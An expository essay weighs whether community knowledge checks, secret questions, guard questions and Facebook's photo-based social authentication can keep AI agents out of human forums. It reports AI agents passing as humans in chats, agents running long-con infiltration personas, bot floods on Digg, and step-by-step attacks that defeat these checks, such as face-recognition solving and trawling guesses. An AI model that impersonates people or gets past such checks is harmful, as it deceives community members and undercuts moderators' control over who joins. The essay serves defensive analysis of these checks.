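# Can community-specific knowledge checks keep capable AI agents out of human spaces?

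## What an entry check has to prove

An entry check is a test that a group sets for strangers before it lets them in. One of the oldest on record gave English the word "shibboleth". The story is in chapter 12 of *Judges*, cited here from the US Catholic bishops' (USCCB) edition. The men of Gilead have beaten the men of Ephraim and hold the fords of the Jordan, which the losers must cross to escape. The guards ask each man whether he is an Ephraimite. If he answers no, they tell him to say "Shibboleth", and they kill him if he says "Sibboleth". Forty-two thousand Ephraimites die, according to the text. According to a note in the edition, the word meant "ear of grain" or "torrent of water", and the two peoples probably spoke the same dialect, with a small regional difference in the first sound that was enough to identify an Ephraimite.

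The guards' opening question was nearly useless because a man could easily lie. Having him say the word worked better because he could not change, on the spot, how he had spoken since childhood.

A shibboleth now means any word, usage or reference that marks its user as a member of a group, and online communities use the idea in a much milder form. A forum for people who restore old radios might ask a newcomer which part usually fails first in a certain model. This is a knowledge check, an entry test that admits anyone who gives an answer members are expected to know. Its weakness is that anyone who learns the answer passes, whereas an Ephraimite at the Jordan might have known the right pronunciation and still failed to produce it.

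For a long time that weakness mattered little against automated programs, because a program written to fill in forms on thousands of sites couldn't answer a question used on only one. AI agents may be able to. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that acts through software, such as by browsing, registering accounts and posting, with little or no human help.

### Four claims about an applicant

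People who run communities tend to say that they want to keep the bots out. That wish bundles together at least four claims about an applicant:

- presence: a human is there now, answering;
- membership: the applicant belongs to the group that the community is for;
- uniqueness: each person has one account;
- continuity: the same human, and not an agent, will do the posting later.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. A reporter who poses as a radio restorer is present but is not a member. A genuine restorer who keeps a second account to win arguments violates uniqueness. Doing this on a larger scale is called a Sybil attack, in which one person or operator runs many accounts that appear to be different people.

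The table compares four common checks against the claims. A CAPTCHA is an automated puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who they are.

| Check | Presence | Membership | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge check | Only if software cannot find the answer | Partly: it shows access to the answer | No | No |
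| CAPTCHA | Only if software cannot solve the puzzle | No | No | No |
| Moderator who reads an application | A guess from the text | Yes, as a judgement | Only if the applications look alike | No |
| Personhood credential | A person enrolled at some point | No | Yes, up to a limit | No |

The credential does the most to prove uniqueness. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. Holders can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential that nobody has used there before, without revealing which one it is. The design relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography.

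None of the four checks establishes continuity, and it is hard to see how an entry check could, because continuity is a prediction about later conduct. Adler and colleagues concede that under their own proposal, someone could verify a single dating profile and then hand it to an agent to run a scam. Where a site sets no limit on accounts per credential, they expect "authentication farms", in which people verify themselves and pass the accounts on to AI. They reply that a limit keeps the damage small, because one false profile deceives fewer people than a hundred. They also want holders to re-authenticate from time to time, and they point out that a site can bar the credential of anyone it catches. This is a good answer for a large platform, but it seems weaker for a forum of a few hundred people, where one trusted account can do a lot of harm.

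### Who applies

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a proposal for websites that want to admit AI agents but refuse cruder programs, distinguishes entrants by what they use on each attempt. A human uses time and attention, a language model uses computing power on every answer, and a simple script uses almost nothing per request. Knowledge checks stop scripts best. A script fails any question its author did not foresee, but it passes every time once the author has looked up the answer and stored it.

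AI agents run in bulk cost more per attempt and need no such preparation. Digg, a link-sharing site that relaunched in early 2026, laid off staff that March. Reuters reported that the company had faced an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts, which undermined its voting. Chowdhry, in *Digg*, adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and outside vendors, before it closed its open beta. This is the company's own account, and its chief executive also admitted that it had not found a market against established rivals, so bots may be only part of why it failed.

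A patient infiltrator, by contrast, wants access to one particular community, takes the entry test by hand if necessary, and then has an agent keep the account active. This kind of slow deception used to take a lot of human labour, but Adler and colleagues speculated in 2024 that agents could run many "long con" schemes at once, for example by building up false personas inside the volunteer projects that maintain important software. With or without AI, the infiltrator would pass most knowledge checks after an hour of reading a forum's archive.

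Some applicants are real people who post AI-written text. Such an applicant is human, may well belong, and has one account, so every claim holds except continuity, which holds only in part because a human decides to post but a model writes the words. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) suggests that people who do this may see some reward. Communities disagree on whether it is an offence at all. AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, allows some use of AI, according to Gilbert, one of its moderators, in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026).

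The categories also overlap. Computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (November 2026) relays a letter from a moderator who had removed a new member's post because it looked machine-written. The member protested, and soon afterwards several new accounts appeared and took the member's side. They could have been friends, agents, or one person using several accounts. It is unclear from the letter which they were, and an entry check that tested only membership would not have revealed it either.

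The last entrant is a bot that uses a human relay, passing the challenge to a paid or willing person who answers it. Adler and colleagues put the price of solving a CAPTCHA this way at a fraction of a cent. The puzzle correctly confirms that a human is present, but the human leaves as soon as the bot is in. Knowledge checks have a small advantage against relays, because a worker picked at random can read distorted letters but probably knows nothing about old radios. The advantage shrinks if the worker can ask a chatbot.

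### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent can now search the web and read a community's rules, its public archive and other pages on the subject before it answers a question, so it can find answers that exist in public text. The puzzles that guard many registration forms are also a weak obstacle, as the section on CAPTCHAs explains. To pass as a member afterwards, the agent has to remember what it has said, keep up a persona, and write in the group's usual tone and vocabulary.

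*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), a study in which middle-school pupils tried to identify agents in a live group chat, shows that this can be done with a simple setup. The agent's instructions contain a persona (one is Jordan K, who likes spicy food and drums) and a running record of the conversation, which serves as its memory. The model first decides whether to speak and writes down a reason, such as a chance to build a connection. It then selects a type of action and writes a reply of one to ten words in the style of the children around it. One worked example is "ramen squad lets gooo". In another, a second player claims the agent's name, and the agent accuses that player of being the fake.

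Imitating one particular person is harder. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, took 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles, gave six models a writing sample from each, and asked for new text in the same style. They measured the results with software that places texts by the same author close together. The average distance was 0.20 between texts by the same person and 0.37 between texts by different people, and an imitation counted as a success if it came within about 0.26 of the sample. This was difficult for most of the models. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample. The models dated from January 2026 and the prompts were deliberately simple, so a determined operator might do better now. A newcomer, however, has no earlier writing to match and has to sound like a member, but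 not like any particular one. The difficulty of imitating individuals therefore does more to protect established members from impersonation than to keep AI agents from joining.

Groups of agents left to themselves also behave differently from groups of people. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compared gossip on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site populated by AI agents, with gossip on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. Among threads with replies that the researchers could classify, someone challenged another poster's statement in 65.1% of the human threads and 21.3% of the agent threads. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that software could distinguish Moltbook posts from Reddit posts with high accuracy, but it leaves open whether this would work on other agents that appear on human platforms.

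Operators can remove an AI agent's tendency to agree too much, so excessive agreement is not a reliable sign of AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed agents in three-member text-chat teams and gave some of them a contrarian stance. Participants noticed that those agents were more quarrelsome but were no better at recognising them as AI.

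### Two kinds of error

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of bots it admits, and its false rejection rate is the share of eligible people it turns away. Shibboleths have long caused false rejections. After the 1923 Kantō earthquake, Japanese mobs used phrases that Koreans found hard to pronounce to identify and kill them. The mobs also killed some Okinawans, whose accents sounded foreign to them.

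Lowering one rate usually raises the other. Suppose a check gives each applicant a score *s* for how much they seem to belong, and admits everyone whose score is at least *t*. The false acceptance rate is the share of bots with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine applicants with *s* < *t*. If some bots score higher than some genuine applicants, no value of *t* separates the two groups perfectly, and raising *t* to refuse more bots also refuses more genuine applicants. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same tradeoff for unlocking a phone with biometrics, where a good setting might let in a stranger once in 10,000 tries and shut out the owner once in 100,000. To lower both rates at once, a community needs a test on which the two groups' scores overlap less.

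In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, judgements of humans and agents overlapped almost completely. Its 786 participants made 1,572 judgements, choosing "human", "AI" or "not sure". If each judgement were an admission decision, a lenient gatekeeper who refused only those judged to be AI would have let in 68% of the agents and turned away 28% of the humans. A strict gatekeeper who also refused every "not sure" would have let in 52% of the agents and turned away 44% of the humans. The stricter rule would have reduced one error by 16 points and increased the other by 16, about the same trade-off as refusing additional entrants at random.

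The participants were strangers in short conversations, and an experienced moderator in their own community may do better. Still, participants who knew more about AI had no measurable advantage. The chats contained usable evidence, since software could classify the speakers with high accuracy, but people relied on the wrong cues, such as speed, fluency and a scripted feel. A two-sentence application would give software much less evidence.

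The share of newcomers who are agents also depends on who applies, not just on the two rates. If 900 agents and 100 people apply, a check with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5% admits 90 agents and 95 people, so nearly half the newcomers are agents. Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an operator who applies 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one account in.

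Genuine applicants seldom have that kind of persistence. Gilbert writes that moderators once judged expertise and "now we also evaluate humanity", and that the AskHistorians team sometimes bans real people it believes are bots. The forum has an appeals system, but Gilbert has watched people withdraw after moderators wrongly flagged their writing as AI.

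## Secret questions at Google

The largest measurements of both errors in a knowledge check come from account recovery, the procedure for getting back into an account after losing the password. Many websites have relied on a secret question for this. When opening the account, the user chose a question such as "What was your first pet's name?" and typed an answer, which the site stored. Anyone who later gave the same answer could set a new password. The main alternative is a one-time code or link. *Lost and Found* (Rao, 2025) explains that the provider sends it by a method agreed beforehand.

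A secret question is a knowledge check that only one person should pass. A false acceptance lets a stranger into the account, and a false rejection can lock the owner out permanently. Microsoft researchers Reeder and Schechter (2011) describe five ways a question can fail. The owner may have no answer, for example because they never had a pet, or may have forgotten it. An attacker may already know the answer, guess it because it is common, or look it up. In 2008, an intruder got into the webmail account of US vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin by using public information to guess that she had met her husband at Wasilla High School.

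Such information is often easy to get. Naked Security's *Yup, we really are terrible at those password recovery questions* cites earlier research that found people routinely listed the answers to 16% of questions on their social networking profiles. Birth and marriage records were enough to work out the mother's maiden name of at least 30% of Texans. The researcher Chris Karlof sent people deceptive emails asking for their answers, and 92% gave them.

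### Guessing without knowing the victim

An attacker who wants Palin's email has to research her, but one who would accept any account can instead try popular answers on thousands of strangers' accounts. Bonneau, Just and Matthews (2010), in *What's in a Name?*, call this second approach a trawling attack and calculate how well it should work.

The result depends on how unevenly people's answers are distributed. Rank the answers to a question from most to least common, and let *p*₁ be the share of users who gave the most common one, *p*₂ the share who gave the next, and so on. An attacker who gets *k* guesses per account will try the *k* most common answers, so the chance of success is

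*λ*(*k*) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

Suppose a third of users gave the same answer, and the next three most common answers were each given by an eighteenth of users. One guess would open a third of the accounts, and four guesses would open half (1/3 + 3/18). If there were instead eight equally common answers, four guesses would still open half the accounts, but one guess would open only an eighth. In the uneven case, the other half of the users might have given thousands of different answers, but this doesn't affect the attacker, who moves on to the next account without trying them.

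A question can therefore look safe on average and still be easy to attack. By Shannon entropy, a standard measure of average uncertainty, American surnames are about as unpredictable as a random pick from 30,000 equally common names. Against an attacker with three guesses, they are only as strong as a pick from about 150. The many rare surnames raise the average but don't protect people with common names like Smith.

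Bonneau, Just and Matthews applied this method to official records of names, pet registrations and places, and to names from 269 million public Facebook profiles. For most kinds of answer, three guesses would open at least roughly one account in 80. Some populations were much more exposed. Guessing "Kim" once would be right for about 22% of South Korean surnames.

A site can defend against guessing by refusing popular answers. Bonneau, Just and Matthews calculate that rejecting 10% of surname answers, concentrated on the most common names, would make a three-guess attack about twelve times less likely to succeed. But the site would have to reject about 94% of users who answer "Smith" and ask them a different question.

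### What people had really answered

These calculations used names in the population as a stand-in for the answers people give, but Google had the answers themselves. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) describe their work in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* as the first analysis of a large real-world set of these answers. They used hundreds of millions of answers to measure how common each one was, and about 11 million recovery claims from 2013 to measure how often people could answer their own questions.

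The best-known result is that a single guess at "What is your favorite food?" would have been right for 19.7% of English-speaking users. *New Research*, Google's own summary of the findings, gives that guess as "pizza" (Bursztein and Caron, 2015).

The weak questions differed by language. With ten guesses, an attacker would have had a 21% chance of guessing a Spanish speaker's father's middle name, a 39% chance of guessing a Korean speaker's city of birth, and a 43% chance of guessing a Korean speaker's favourite food.

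To do this, an attacker has to know which answers are popular. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* also reports that the researchers used a crowdsourcing service to ask 1,000 people two of the questions. The survey took less than a day and cost $100, and the resulting list of answers was very effective for guessing.

These percentages measure the protection a secret question gives on its own, not the share of Google accounts that attackers took over. Bonneau and colleagues explain in their slides that most companies limit the number of attempts and that at Google a correct answer was not enough to recover an account.

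False answers made the questions less secure because people tend to invent the same ones. In a survey, 37% of people who admitted giving false answers said they had done so to make their answers harder to guess, and 15%, according to Naked Security, wanted answers that were easier to remember. An invented answer does protect an individual against a search of public records, but other users may have invented it too. Real frequent flyer numbers are all different, so one guess should almost never work, yet the best single guess would have been right for 4.2% of English-speaking users. If only a tenth of users made up a number and four in ten of those made up the same one, *p*₁ would already be 4%.

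### Memorable or secure

Owners also often failed their own checks. About 40% of Google's English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answer when they needed it, while more than 80% of the same group succeeded with a code sent by text message and nearly 75% with one sent by email. False answers contributed to these failures too, because people remembered them less reliably than true ones.

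Users became less likely to recall their answers as time passed. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives success rates for "favorite food" of 74% after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Tastes change, and a person who now prefers sushi may not remember typing "pizza".

Users were worst at remembering the answers to the questions that should have been the safest, those with the most varied answers. They recalled their library card number 22% of the time and their frequent flyer number 9% of the time. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it is "next to impossible" to find questions that are both secure and memorable.

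The conflict is not perfectly regular. City of birth was both easier to remember and harder to guess than father's middle name, so some questions are simply better than others. Even the better ones were poor, though, and combining them did not help much. Bursztein and Caron worked out what would happen if Google required both answers (it never did):

| Required answer | Owners who recall it | Chance of guessing it in ten tries |
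|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both | 59% | 1% |

Adding the second question reduces false acceptances to 1% but raises the false rejection rate from 21% for city of birth alone to 41% for both questions together.

People who know the account holder can also guess the answers. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) asked participants to answer the questions then in use at AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo!, and asked their acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail password guessed 17% correctly. *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, a press report on the study, gives a figure of 28% for trusted acquaintances and reports that there were 130 participants. Within six months, participants had forgotten 20% of their own answers.

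Schechter and colleagues also tried the statistical attack on a small scale. They guessed 13% of the answers within five tries by using the most popular answers of the other participants. They attribute this partly to their participants coming from the same area. The figure is therefore less useful as an estimate for the whole internet, but it suggests a risk for any close-knit group, since people with similar backgrounds give similar answers.

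Reeder and Schechter found that secret questions people wrote themselves were no better than standard ones. Their sample included "What color are my eyes?" They argue that this is unsurprising because the writer has to think of something memorable that is also uncommon, absent from the web and unknown to acquaintances, and most people do not keep all of this in mind.

### Questions against real hijackers

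The studies so far estimate what an attacker could do, while *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examines what attackers did. When a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new place or device, Google asks for extra proof, such as the answer to a question only the owner should know or a challenge that requires the owner's phone (Google, 2019).

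Doerfler and colleagues collected more than 350,000 challenges that Google had served to hijackers, nearly all in the spring of 2018. About 300,000 went to bots using leaked or guessed passwords. Another 50,867 went to phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into a fake page, and 453 went to attackers who had singled out particular victims. The researchers counted a challenge as preventing a hijacking if the attacker answered wrongly or gave up.

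The table gives the share of attempts that each challenge prevented, with margins of error at 95% confidence. A dash means there were too few cases to give a figure.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a security question | – | 93% ± 4 | – |
| State the recovery email address | 73% ± 2 | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
| State the phone number on file | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
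| State the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | – |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Tap "Yes" on the owner's phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |

Doerfler and colleagues report in their abstract that knowledge challenges prevented as few as 73% of bot attempts and 10% of phishing attempts. The lowest rate for bots came from asking for the recovery email address, and the lowest for phishing came from asking for the last login location. Results varied so much among the knowledge challenges that an average would mean little.

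Bots that passed a challenge probably already had the answer. They solved 27% of recovery-email challenges, and Doerfler and colleagues think the answers came from breaches, which had exposed billions of email records. The bots did not seem to have phone numbers or login locations, although the samples for both were small. Some bots may have been checking only whether a password worked and never tried the challenge, in which case the table understates how often bots that tried would pass.

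Phishers had a better source in the victims themselves. A fake page that collects a password can also ask for a phone number and record the visitor's location.

The security question was an apparent exception, preventing 93% of phishing attempts because victims had forgotten their answers and could not give them to phishers. When phishers did submit an answer, it was wrong 78% of the time. But genuine owners trying to recover an account passed the question only 22% of the time, so it was of little use for recovery.

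Device challenges did better because they required a particular phone, which an attacker could not get from a leaked database. They were still open to a relay in which the phisher triggers a text message and the victim unwittingly passes on the code by typing it into a fake page. Prompts on the phone did better than codes, probably because they show the device and location behind the sign-in, so the owner may notice that something is wrong.

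They also caused trouble for genuine users. In an experiment on sign-ins from familiar devices, 35% of users passed the phone prompt, while 64% gave the correct phone number. Users could skip the test after five seconds, so the real pass rates were probably higher. Across all login challenges, about half of sign-ins failed in the same session, but 97% of users got into their accounts within a week. Google could use a strict check partly because people could sign in later from a device it recognised.

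### What carries over to community questions

Forum questions involve a similar conflict between memorable and secure answers. A question that nearly every member can answer is probably about something they discuss in public, while one too obscure to look up will also exclude some members. A question is also easy to guess if one answer is much more common than the others. For example, someone who has never seen a particular old radio can guess that a capacitor usually fails first and have a good chance of being right.

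Limits on guessing are harder to apply to forums. Google could count failed attempts against an existing account, but someone applying to a forum has no account yet and can return with a new email address. Google also used signals about devices and networks, while a small forum may have little besides its question. Google's system as a whole blocked more than 99.99% of automated hijacking attempts, a much better record than any question could achieve.

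Community members would probably forget their answers less often than the figures for Google's users suggest. Google's users had to reproduce something they had typed months or years before, and some had given false answers. A radio restorer draws on knowledge they use regularly, although any test of recall is still a burden on people with poor memory.

A leaked answer, however, does more damage on a forum than it did at Google, where each user had a separate answer and a phisher who obtained one gained access to one account. Forum members all share the same answer, so one leak can let in any number of bots until the moderators change the question.

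A more basic difference is that secret questions tested identity. They were meant to reject everyone except the account owner, and none of these studies tested whether a human was answering. The bots of 2018 failed challenges because they lacked the right data, and a bot with the owner's phone number could have passed as easily as the owner. The bots' failure rates are therefore weak evidence that questions can separate people from software.

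Those bots also had no language model. In 2010, Bonneau, Just and Matthews could include in their scheme a "blind" attacker, who guesses without understanding the question. This might happen when a user wrote the question and software cannot interpret it. A language model can read the question, so unusual wording no longer offers much protection, and it can probably suggest the popular answers without a $100 survey. Bonneau, Just and Matthews also assumed that researching a victim was powerful but took too much work per target to scale. An AI agent can now do much of that work.

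## Questions only friends should be able to answer

A guard question is one that a member of a social group writes so that the group can answer it and other people can't. This is closer to what an online community wants from an entry test than a secret question, which should let in only one person.

*Access Control by Testing for Shared Knowledge* (Toomim, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) proposed guard questions for sharing photos online. The usual method was to list who could see an album. A mother who wanted to show pictures of her children to 80 relatives and family friends had to find 80 email addresses. A man who wanted to hide pictures of his new girlfriend from his ex might have to remove the ex from his friends list, which she could find insulting. With a guard question, the mother could ask viewers for cousin Lilly's favourite phrase instead of listing anybody.

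The researchers asked 31 people to find photos that they wanted to show to some people but not others, and to write a question to protect each one. They found 179 photos and wrote 168 distinct questions, and couldn't think of a question for only three photos. The median question took eight seconds to write. Most participants (83%) wanted to hide at least one photo from some of their friends or family, so a simple "friends and family" setting would not have been enough.

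| What the question is about | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person sharing the photo | What's my favorite spirit for mixed drinks? | 48% |
| A mutual friend | What was the name of Susan's hairy dog? | 13% |
| A place or event | In what country did I work in Europe? | 12% |
| The guesser | What river did we float down for Keith's B-Day? | 10% |
| An inside joke | Spiky red hair on the dance floor drink | 8% |
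| General knowledge | The "AP" in AP Stats stands for? | 6% |

Toomim and colleagues then hired ten strangers per question on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each one ten guesses at the answer. Each worker earned five cents for trying, plus 75 cents for a correct answer within three guesses or 25 cents for a later one. The strangers guessed right 6% of the time within three guesses and 11% within ten. The people who wrote the questions had expected 14%, so on average their questions were slightly safer than they thought.

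Some questions were much weaker than their writers realised. The researchers examined the seven with the most unexpected correct guesses. Five had only a few possible answers, such as a colour, a small number or a day of the week. Workers could answer the other two by typing the question into Google and browsing the first page of results.

Answers can also become public by accident. The table includes a question about Susan's hairy dog, and the same paper's acknowledgements mention that the lead author's mother, Susan, had a hairy dog named Bernie. Anyone who searches for the question today may well find the paper.

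Software also has to check whether an answer is close enough to count. Toomim and colleagues wrote a short program that allowed spelling mistakes and extra words but rejected synonyms and abbreviations. It wrongly accepted "2003 2004 2005 2006 2007" when the answer was "2005 and 2007". Similarly, someone could get around a three-guess limit by naming all seven days of the week in a single guess. The researchers suggested letting the question's writer choose whether to require an exact match. A language model could probably grade answers better than this program did, and would turn away fewer friends who phrased an answer differently.

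### Who was missing from the test

All the guessers were strangers. Toomim and colleagues did not test whether the intended friends could answer, so the study gives a false acceptance rate for outsiders but no false rejection rate. They also did not test people who knew the photo's owner but whom the question was meant to keep out, such as an ex.

*Social Access Control for Social Media Using Shared Knowledge Questions* (Toomim, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) describes a Facebook prototype meant to deter guessing through embarrassment. It logged every attempt and showed the log to the owner, so an ex who kept guessing would risk being caught. The log also showed which friends had forgotten an answer, and the owner could then let them in by hand.

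Embarrassment does little to deter bot operators, because someone who applies to a forum under 20 invented names has no reputation there to lose. Each name also gets a fresh set of guesses. As a fallback, Toomim and colleagues proposed limiting the total number of guesses at a question. Once the limit was reached, nobody could get in until the owner had checked or changed the question. That may suit a family album, but on an open forum a bot could use up the guesses every morning and shut out genuine applicants.

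### One answer for everyone

Toomim and colleagues listed several other possible uses for guard questions, including screening mailing list subscribers and "subgroup CAPTCHAs", but did not develop the idea. An earlier draft, *Using Shared Knowledge Questions for Authentication and Access Control*, contains the phrase "subculture-specific Captchas", which is a fair description of the questions about old radios that a radio forum asks newcomers.

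An ordinary CAPTCHA generates a new puzzle for each visitor, so solving one doesn't give away the answer to the next. A guard question has the same answer for everyone, so a single leak can let in every later bot until someone changes the question. Suppose 50 bots a day try to join a forum that changes its question every 30 days, and one of them leaks the answer on day three. About 1,350 bots could get in over the remaining 27 days.

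Moderators can at least change the question easily. Writing a new one takes almost no time if eight seconds is typical, and they don't have to send anyone the answer, as they would with a shared password. But they have to know that the old answer has leaked, and bots that join and stay quiet for a while give them no reason to suspect it.

It is tempting to estimate the danger from the average guessing rate, in the same way as for an operator who keeps applying. If each of *n* strangers had the same independent chance *p* of guessing the answer to any question, the chance that at least one would succeed is

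1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 11%, the chance that at least one of ten strangers answers correctly is 69%, and with 50 strangers it is over 99%. By this reasoning, every guard question would soon fail.

The formula overstates the danger because questions are not equally hard. Suppose a fifth of the questions are easy enough that 55% of strangers can guess each one, and nobody can guess the rest. The average success rate is still 11%, but ten strangers together would guess the answers to only about 20% of the questions. A thousand would do no better because nobody can guess the other 80%.

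The real questions seem to have been uneven in this way. According to the earlier draft, at least 143 of the 168 were each guessed correctly by fewer than a fifth of the people who tried. When the writers misjudged a question, they had usually expected a few people to guess it and nobody did.

So the 11% average is little help in judging a particular forum's question. Bots will get past a weak question almost immediately. Guessing may never work on a strong one, but the answer could still leak, or an agent could look it up.

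### What an agent can look up

Some of the strangers in 2008 searched the web for answers, but they were working for a few cents and presumably did not search for long. An AI agent can keep trying for much longer. It would know what "AP" stands for without searching. It could try the five or six most popular spirits, and it might find out from someone's LinkedIn profile which country they had worked in.

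*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can piece together from scattered posts. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and when it gave a name it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

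These users had not tried to hide, so most pseudonymous people would be harder to identify. In a more realistic test, the agent read partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and identified nine, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. Identifying someone is also the reverse of answering a guard question, which starts from a known person or group and asks for an obscure fact. But both tasks depend on connecting details from different places. The low cost matters more when many bots can share an answer. If an agent spent $4 finding the answer in the example above, that would be about 0.3 cents for each of the 1,350 accounts.

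Questions are most likely to keep AI agents out if nobody has written down the answers. One such question may be which drink a few friends named after someone's red hair. Families and groups of friends have plenty of this knowledge because they spend time together offline. An online community has much less of it, because even its inside jokes are usually in its archive.

Agents can also help the people who write the questions. Toomim and colleagues imagined software that would search the web for weak questions and suggest alternatives. A moderator can now test a draft question by asking an AI agent to find the answer. If the agent finds it, the question is no good. If it doesn't, the question may still be weak, since another agent might search harder.

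### Naming friends in photos

Facebook avoided the problem of a shared answer by generating a different test for each user. In January 2011 it announced "social authentication", which asked people to name their friends in photos. eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* quotes Alex Rice, a security engineer at the company, who wrote that hackers on the other side of the world might know a user's password, but "they don't know who your friends are". Rice also presented the test as an improvement on CAPTCHAs, which don't stop human attackers.

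Facebook's test could appear when someone entered the right password from a new place or device. Each of its seven pages showed three photos of one friend and six names to choose from. To pass, the user had to pick the right name on at least five pages within about five minutes. Facebook already had the photos and the answers because its users tag each other's faces with names. Someone who chose names at random would pass about once in 500 attempts.

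Genuine users sometimes had trouble too. People tag objects as a joke, and *All Your Face Are Belong to Us* (Polakis, Lancini and colleagues, 2012) found a recognisable human face in only 84% of 2,667 test photos. Users with hundreds of loose contacts could also struggle to name them. Facebook sometimes let people skip the test by giving their date of birth, which an attacker could often read on the victim's profile.

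Polakis and colleagues built a program to pass the test without knowing anybody. They assumed that the attacker already had the password, since this was the situation Facebook had designed the test for. The program worked in four steps:

1. It downloaded the victim's list of friends.
2. It could then send friend requests from fake accounts, to see photos that were not public.
3. It collected the friends' photos, cut out the tagged faces and used them to train face recognition software.
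4. When the test appeared, it compared each photo with the faces of the six people listed and chose the best match.

Much of this material was public. About 47% of users left their friends list open, and 71% of the 236,752 users the researchers examined had at least one public album. Users who hid their own photos could still be exposed, because friends might post photos of them and tag them. An attacker who sent no friend requests could obtain named faces for at least 42% of the tagged friends Facebook might include in a test.

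To try the program on real tests, the researchers created 11 dummy accounts, added friends, and logged in through servers around the world so that Facebook would flag the logins as suspicious. They collected 127 tests. Using only public data, the program solved 28 of them (22%) and took about 44 seconds per test. In another 71 (56%), it recognised the friend on three or four pages. An attacker who guessed the remaining pages would have about a 13% chance of passing with three correct pages and a 42% chance with four.

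Friend requests would have made the attack much stronger. Earlier studies had found that between 60% and 90% of people accepted requests from fake profiles. Polakis and colleagues did not want to collect private photos, so they simulated this attack with public ones. The program passed on average with only ten faces per friend, and got all seven pages right with 120.

A 22% success rate would be poor for an attacker who wanted one particular account, but good enough for one with a long list of stolen passwords, which was the kind of attacker Facebook had in mind.

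### When the attacker is a friend

*Social Authentication* (Kim, Tang and Anderson, 2012) raised a different objection, that people often want privacy from those close to them. Someone having an affair worries about a partner finding out, and the partner can probably name most of the same friends.

The risk depends on how many friends the two people share. Suppose the account owner has *n* friends, the attacker knows *m* of them, and the test asks about *k* friends chosen at random, all of whom the attacker has to name. The chance of passing is at least

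(*m*/*n*) × ((*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1)) × … × ((*m* − *k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1)) × *ρ*ᵏ

where *ρ* is the chance of recognising a person one knows in a given photo. If the owner has 100 friends, the test asks about three, and *ρ* is 99%, an attacker who knows 60 of them has a 21% chance. One who knows 90 has a 70% chance. Using data from seven Facebook networks, Kim and colleagues found that people whose friends mostly knew each other were generally the most exposed.

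They proposed choosing the friends from separate groups, such as family, school and work, because few outsiders know people in all of them. In their calculations, three questions chosen this way gave about as much protection as ten chosen at random. A hobby forum can't do this because it is only one group. It also has a different problem with insiders: all of them should pass its entry test, but a member could give the answer away or use it to bring in agents.

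Light Blue Touchpaper's *Social authentication* describes the researchers' conversation with Facebook's security team. The company said it had built the test to stop large-scale phishing and knew it was weak against friends and former lovers, but said the police and the courts were an effective remedy in those cases. It accepted that face recognition could defeat the test on a small scale, but said its protections against scraping, the automated copying of pages, would prevent large-scale attacks.

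The reply about phishing seems reasonable, because a check can work against one kind of attacker but not another. The claim about scraping is harder to accept, because Polakis and colleagues collected 16 million public photos without being stopped. Kim and colleagues also thought the exchange pointed to a more general problem, that users wanted protection from people they knew while the company wanted protection from criminal gangs.

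### The redesign of 2014

Two years later, some of the researchers who had broken the test tried to repair it. *Faces in the Distorting Mirror* (Polakis, Ilia and colleagues, 2014) first describes an even simpler attack. Facebook's test reused photos that people had posted, so an attacker who had already downloaded them could look for the identical picture and read its tag, without recognising any faces. When the attacker had all the photos, this method identified over 98% of them and passed every test. Searching 40,000 photos took just over a second.

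The researchers then looked for photos that people could recognise and software could not. They sorted tagged photos with face.com, a recognition service that Facebook had bought, and gave 90 Facebook users tests made from photos of their own friends:

| Photos in the test | Tests taken | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a face and can recognise it | 362 | 98.9% |
| Software finds a face but can't recognise it | 347 | 99.1% |
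| Software probably finds no face | 335 | 82.1% |

People did just as well when the software failed to recognise the face. Even when there was probably no face to see, they passed most of the tests, because they remembered the photo or recognised a pet, a haircut or an object.

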